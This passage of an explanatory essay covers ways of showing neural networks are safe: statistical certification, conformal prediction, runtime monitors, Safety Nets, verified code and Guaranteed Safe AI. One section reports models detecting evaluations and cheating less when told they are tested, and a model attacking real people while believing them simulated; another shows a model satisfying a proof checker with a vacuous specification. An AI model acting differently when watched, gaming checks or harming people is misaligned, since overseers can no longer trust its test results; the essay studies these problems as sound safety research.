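RoMA can report a tiny failure probability even when no sampled copy fails, because it extrapolates from ordinary scores to extreme ones. This lets it report a probability below 3/n, but the result is only as reliable as the extrapolation. Suppose that the scores for a picture average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that failures begin at 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, where a normal curve has only about one billionth of its area left. Now suppose that one altered copy in a million contains a pattern of noise that makes the network miss the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99.9% chance of containing none of these. Its scores can still fit a normal curve, so RoMA would report one failure in a billion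 when the true rate is a thousand times higher. The test for normality can't reveal the error, because it only examines scores in the sample. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failures more common than one in a billion. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities, and it took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. RoMA was also accurate on language models given sentences with typing errors, although the scores often failed the test for normality. It estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of the altered sentences left the answer unchanged, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But with failure rates of about 6%, counting the failures in a sample would have worked too. Even the smaller error, a tenth of a percentage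 point, is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

The margin of error in gRoMA doesn't assume a normal curve, since it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded scores. To estimate a rate to within m with confidence 1 − α, the inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2m²)

samples. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Counting trials without a failure would take only 4.6 × 10⁹ for the same limit and confidence. Levy and Perl admit that the inequality is very conservative. They illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but report no measurements.

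Two features of the procedure could also cause a certificate to overstate the network's reliability. gRoMA starts from pictures that the network classifies correctly and measures how often changing them leads to a wrong answer. If a detector misses wheelchair users even in unaltered pictures, the calculation leaves those pictures out. Levy and Perl also let a developer whose network fails retrain it and try again. If an unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer submits 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so an authority would have to count the failed attempts.

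Still, anyone who can query the network can repeat the test and may get a result that contradicts the developer's claim. The proposal also requires a public body to set the acceptable level of failure before anyone measures it.

### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl suggest conformal prediction as a possible way to avoid relying on the normal curve. This method gives a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

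One method uses 99 labelled pictures that played no part in training. Each picture gets a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the right answer, and q is the 90th smallest score. For a new picture, the method scores each possible answer the same way and returns the set of answers that score at most q, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than q, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds for any network, though a bad one produces larger sets.

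However, the 90% is an average over all pictures. If nine pictures in ten show daylight, the sets could be right 95% of the time by day and 45% at night and still average 90%. A developer can calibrate separately for night pictures, but only after identifying night as a separate case and collecting enough examples. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed in 2014 that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

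The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration pictures. With 99 pictures, the true success rate for any particular set typically lies between 87% and 93%. The problem of rare failures also remains, because guaranteeing at most one error in a billion takes about a billion calibration pictures. With fewer, the method has to return every possible answer.

### When the tests don't resemble use

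All these limits depend on test cases arising in the same way as cases in service. A computer running an ACAS Xu network a million times per second would finish 3 × 10⁹ trials in under an hour. It is harder to choose encounters so that each kind is as common in the test as in the sky, and to know the right advice for each encounter.

In Pai's formula, the failure probability depends on P(x), the distribution of inputs, as much as on the network. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test appear at night, the overall miss rate is 0.11%. In a city where half appear at night, the same network misses 0.51%, almost five times as many. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. Hand-written programs have the same problem, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system differs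 greatly from site to site.

If developers know what will change, they can test the network under each condition separately and reweight the results. They can't reweight for something that never appeared in the test, such as a new type of electric scooter. Sometimes the right answers change as well. In a recession, applicants with the same income and savings may default more often than before, so a credit network's old test results overstate its accuracy. Conformal prediction also fails under such changes, as it did for Dovelos's electrode outside the training range.

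### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test results no longer show how it behaves in real use, however carefully the developer has chosen the cases. Hand-written software can do this too. Volkswagen's diesel engine software detected laboratory tests and fully reduced emissions only during them. Investigators could later find the code responsible, but nobody can search a language model's weights for the equivalent lines.

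The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. So evaluators can't assume that the model took the test for ordinary work. But the figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might raise the same suspicion just as often in ordinary conversations.

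Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 for effects of test awareness on behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal signals linked that awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

Experiments that change what a model is told give more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single task in a study that took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

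In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. So a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the results may depend more on what the model infers about the test's purpose than on whether it detects the test.

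A model can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations, where the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real.

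Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If a model passes 3,000 tests, the 0.1% limit on its failure rate applies only to situations that it treats in the same way as those tests, and another million similar tests would not extend that limit to real use. Comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, at least measures how much they differ. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

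### What people accept from drivers and drugs

Despite these limits, testing works on a model of any size, unlike proof. It also doesn't require a formal definition of a pedestrian, only people who can say whether each test picture shows one.

People already trust their lives to statistical evidence. Doctors prescribed many drugs long before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown that patients did better with them. International guidelines from 1994 typically call for at least 100 patients to take a new drug for a year if it is intended for long-term use. According to the guidelines, if none of 100 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate is probably no more than 3% (3/n, where n is the number of patients). Regulators keep collecting reports after approval because rarer side effects appear only when many more people take the drug.

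Driving is a harder case, though not a hopeless one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. That is too far for a test fleet but not for a large fleet in service. However, developers usually change the software several times over that distance, so the miles aren't all driven by the same network.

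The right target may also be lower than for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients long before anyone could show that it fails only once in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

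A human driving test lasts less than an hour, but examiners can also rely on a century of experience with other people who passed it. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained network. Human drivers also make different mistakes, so if low winter sun blinds one, the next may have slowed down in time. When a network fails in that light, every car that runs it can fail on the same morning.

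## Can a system be designed so that less of the network has to be verified?

If neither proof nor testing can show that a network is safe enough, engineers can build the rest of the system so that safety depends less on the network. For example, a physics model that subtracts the average change from its predictions keeps total mass constant whatever its weights are. Engineers can apply the same idea to whole systems by overriding the network where they know it is wrong, handing control to a simpler controller when danger is near, or using the network only to write a program that people can verify.

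### A table of the network's mistakes

The networks that compress the ACAS Xu table get some of the table's answers wrong. A Safety Net stores such a network together with a list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center published a detailed study of this design in August 2026. They used two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, HCAS for advice on turns and VCAS for advice on climbing and descending.

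The list stores the table's advice for every grid point where a network's advice differs from it. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the list. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice, and otherwise it runs the network. The system's advice therefore matches the original table at every grid point. In the results below, 1 MiB is about 1.05 MB.

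| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's quality, since a worse network only makes the list longer. But developers have to compare the network with the table on the computer that will be used in flight, because a rounding difference could reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

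Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs for its table, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. In HCAS, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. With similar spacing, covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network instead of 53,792. The team warns that a Safety Net for the real system would be considerably larger.

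A fairer comparison is with a plain table that holds one byte of advice per grid point, which for VCAS would take about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the Safety Net's size. The Safety Net's list is so large because it stores the coordinates of every correction, using about 280 bytes per correction, whereas in a plain table an entry's position identifies the state. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS total to 20 MiB. Boniol and colleagues built graphs of yes-or-no tests that also store advisories exactly, in under 3 MB for each ACAS Xu table. So a Safety Net gives an exact answer at every grid point, but it is not obviously the smallest way to do so.

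A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. At long range, neighbouring points in HCAS are 5,000 feet apart, so the system treats an intruder at 32,400 feet as if it were at 30,000. The table's best advice for 30,000 feet may not be the best 2,400 feet further out. The original tables interpolate scores between grid points, so a Safety Net's advice can differ from theirs between those points.

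Mathieu Damour and colleagues, who introduced Safety Nets in 2021, also covered the space between the grid points. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to work out which advice the network could give anywhere in each box. If the verifiers could not show that this advice was consistent with the table, the system used the table for that box. This proof covers infinitely many states, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The later study covers every grid point of both systems but not the states between them.

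Both versions need a table of the right answer for every state in advance, and few tasks have such a table. Where a complete one exists, the main reason to use a network is to save memory.

### A simple controller in reserve

Even without a table of right answers, engineers can often prove that a very simple controller keeps a machine safe. They can then let a network control the machine as long as the simple controller could still take over and keep it safe. This design is called the Simplex architecture, and engineers first developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the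 safe controller doesn't have to perform the high-performance controller's task. For example, the backup controller in a car that drives itself to the airport only has to be able to stop the car.

ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way, follows the same pattern. The monitor, the switch and the backup have to meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires, while the complex function can meet a lower one. In principle, this would let a network contribute to a function that regulators would not let it perform alone.

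A stopping distance shows what the monitor has to do. Suppose that a network drives a car at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and that the backup brakes at b = 8 metres per second squared. The braking distance is v²/(2b), or 25 metres. But a monitor that waits until the obstacle is 25 metres away acts too late. It checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. During those t = 0.4 seconds, a faulty network might accelerate at a = 3 metres per second squared. The distance sensor may also read up to e = 1 metre too much. The monitor must therefore brake unless the measured distance is at least

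D = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) + e

which is 8 + 0.24 + 28.09 + 1, or about 37.3 metres. Above that distance, the network can't cause a collision before the next check, even if it accelerates as hard as possible, because the backup can still stop the car. The calculation uses nothing about the network's weights, so it holds equally for a network with three neurons and one with a trillion weights.

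This depends on the monitor being able to sense the car's speed and the grip of the road as well as the distance. If rain halves the braking deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, D rises to 65.4 metres. A monitor that still assumed a dry road would let the car come within 37.3 metres of the obstacle, and the car could then hit it at about 15 metres per second.

Detecting the obstacle is the hardest part. If the monitor relies on the car's camera network to find pedestrians, it misses everyone the network misses. Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can report that something is ahead without recognising it, but the car may brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that the learned detector and the safety component can cooperate. It warns that duplicated components can share design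 faults, particularly when they are learned, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

A cautious monitor also makes the network less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the network can act more freely when the backup can provably recover from a larger set of states. If the proof is too conservative, the backup takes over when there is no danger. They address this by calculating the set for the current conditions and choosing among several backups. In their tests on path-following robots, the system stayed safe both when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate another one was steering.

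Some machines have no simple safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and stopping a car on a motorway creates a new danger. A chatbot can easily fall back on refusing to answer, but its monitor would have to recognise harmful answers, and nobody has a formula for what makes an answer harmful.

### Code with a proof attached

For a task with a written rule, a language model can write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small proof checker can confirm the proof. The model's weights remain unreadable, but nobody needs to read them, because a bank, for example, would run the program instead of the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the work the same way when they had language models write networks from rules.

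*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, describes the product as an implementation, a specification and a proof, whereas ordinary coding benchmarks require only a program that passes a finite set of tests. *AlgoVeri* covers two types of tool. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints to the code and an SMT solver searches for the rest of the proof. In Lean, the author has to construct the proof step by step.

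Language models have quickly become better at writing verified code. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark cites a 96% verification rate when arguing that developers should extract what networks know into verified code instead of deploying the networks. His team is now applying the approach to the messaging app Signal.

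In a small demonstration of such extraction, a network learned to add numbers from examples. An automated method then extracted a Python program from the network, and Tegmark's team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from training. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues reported that a method of this kind recovered programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Those tasks have short exact solutions, but recognising pedestrians may not, and nobody has extracted a short program that does it.

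Verified software can hold up well against attack. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, cites an American military project called HACMS. Its verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Few others followed because writing such proofs by hand took so much work. Language models could reduce that work.

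The remaining risk lies mostly in the specification. Suppose that a bank asks for a program that sorts loan applications by their number, and the model returns this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the specification, which requires the output to be in ascending order. The program discards every application and returns an empty list. An empty list contains nothing out of order, so Dafny accepts the proof. The bank also needed the line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

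Models can also avoid the proof itself, since Dafny lets programmers mark a statement as an assumption or switch off verification for part of a program. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites a system called AxDafny that looks for missing or trivially true specifications and for constructs that bypass the proof, and uses a language model to look for other ways of cheating. *VerusEval* (2026) evaluates specifications that language models have written for Verus, and doesn't treat the verifier's acceptance as sufficient.

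ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) argues that a trusted proof checker is harder for a model to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This holds when people have already checked the specification, but a model that writes its own can satisfy the checker by writing a weaker one. Ammann therefore expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and their assumptions, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and counterexamples. For the sorting program, one example with two applications would have exposed the mistake.

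### Guaranteed Safe AI

Specifying what a sorting program should do only requires describing lists, but specifying that an AI system managing a power grid causes no blackouts requires describing how the grid responds to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for such cases with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which gives a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

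In the cross-wind example, the world model is the equation for the car's position together with the limits on wind and sensor error. The safety specification is that the car never leaves the road. The verifier in that example analysed the network itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier to check only the network's outputs, in which case the network doesn't have to be interpretable.

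Steve Omohundro, a co-author, calls the program that does this checking a gatekeeper. He explains in a comment on a reply to the proposal's critics that the AI system must produce a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks any solution whose proof fails. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can recognise every output that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. A sound gatekeeper would therefore have to block some harmless outputs, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

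Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, as does the image generator that stood in for a camera in the taxiing benchmark. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. A similar scale for specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want.

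The proposal's supporters argue that tests of AI systems, like trial and error with bridges, can't give enough confidence when a failure would be catastrophic. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

### Is there a good enough model of the world?

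Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also compares the proposal with structural engineering but draws the opposite conclusion. Engineers use models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and nobody treats those estimates as guarantees. A proof is about symbols, and Dickson argues that no adequate set of symbols exists for most of the threats that worry people. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified properties of its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

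Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, similarly objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model merely moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

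(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but 37% for a million. The formula is correct, but ε has to be established separately. Supporting a value of one in a million by testing would take about three million independent steps without an error, so the amount of testing that is feasible limits how accurate the world model can be shown to be.

They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the world only well enough for one plan to work, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model could also be another unreadable network. Their last, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing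 them into a world model at least lets others check them.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof, provided the temperature does stay below 50. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people in the same way, by allowing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under each one.

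This works as long as the set is not too large. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared takes about 1.7 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian running at 3 metres per second could cover five metres in any direction. If the model includes this possibility, the car has to slow down for nearly everyone on the pavement. Assuming that people stay on the pavement lets the car drive normally, but the proof then doesn't cover a child who runs after a ball. Nobody has shown that such cautious models can be sound and still prove anything useful for a system that deals with many people. The cross-wind proof does this on a small scale, so one critic, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, went too far in calling it "risible" to claim that such models could do both.

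How much has to be verified depends on the property to be proved. Some researchers want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does would require simulating an entire human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann proposes asking only whether any protein of the virus could help it enter a human cell. A machine that refused every such sequence would also refuse some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would avoid biology in the proof by having a safety board approve a list of sequences and proving only that the machine makes nothing else. Present methods for verifying software could provide that proof, but the board would have to judge which sequences are dangerous.

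Ammann would add a runtime monitor that compares the world model with incoming measurements and switches to a backup when they disagree. The same critic objects that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary, but the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can detect when the model stops fitting. Ammann also suggests a version of Simplex that requires proof only that the backup can still recover the system over the next two steps, not that the main controller is safe. The braking monitor above works in much the same way.

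Ammann says the approach fits systems that science already understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but concedes that it doesn't fit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

### From power grids to firewalls

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. David Dalrymple designed it to show that powerful AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million competition to develop specialised AI, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

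ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because AI had advanced faster than expected and the programme could have the greatest effect where the need was most urgent. According to the May 2026 plan, international agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. One of them has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

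Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Ammann now directs it. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple has moved away from the formal-verification agenda and no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI is plausible, but still regards verified products and proof tools as essential.

None of these reasons is that an attempt to model the physical world failed, so the change doesn't settle the dispute with Dickson. It does move the programme to software, where the objection is weakest because exact rules already define what a program does. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. The world model for a firewall can consist of little more than the messages that might reach it, and a proof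 can cover all of them. The proof would not cover an attacker who enters the building and connects a laptop behind the firewall.
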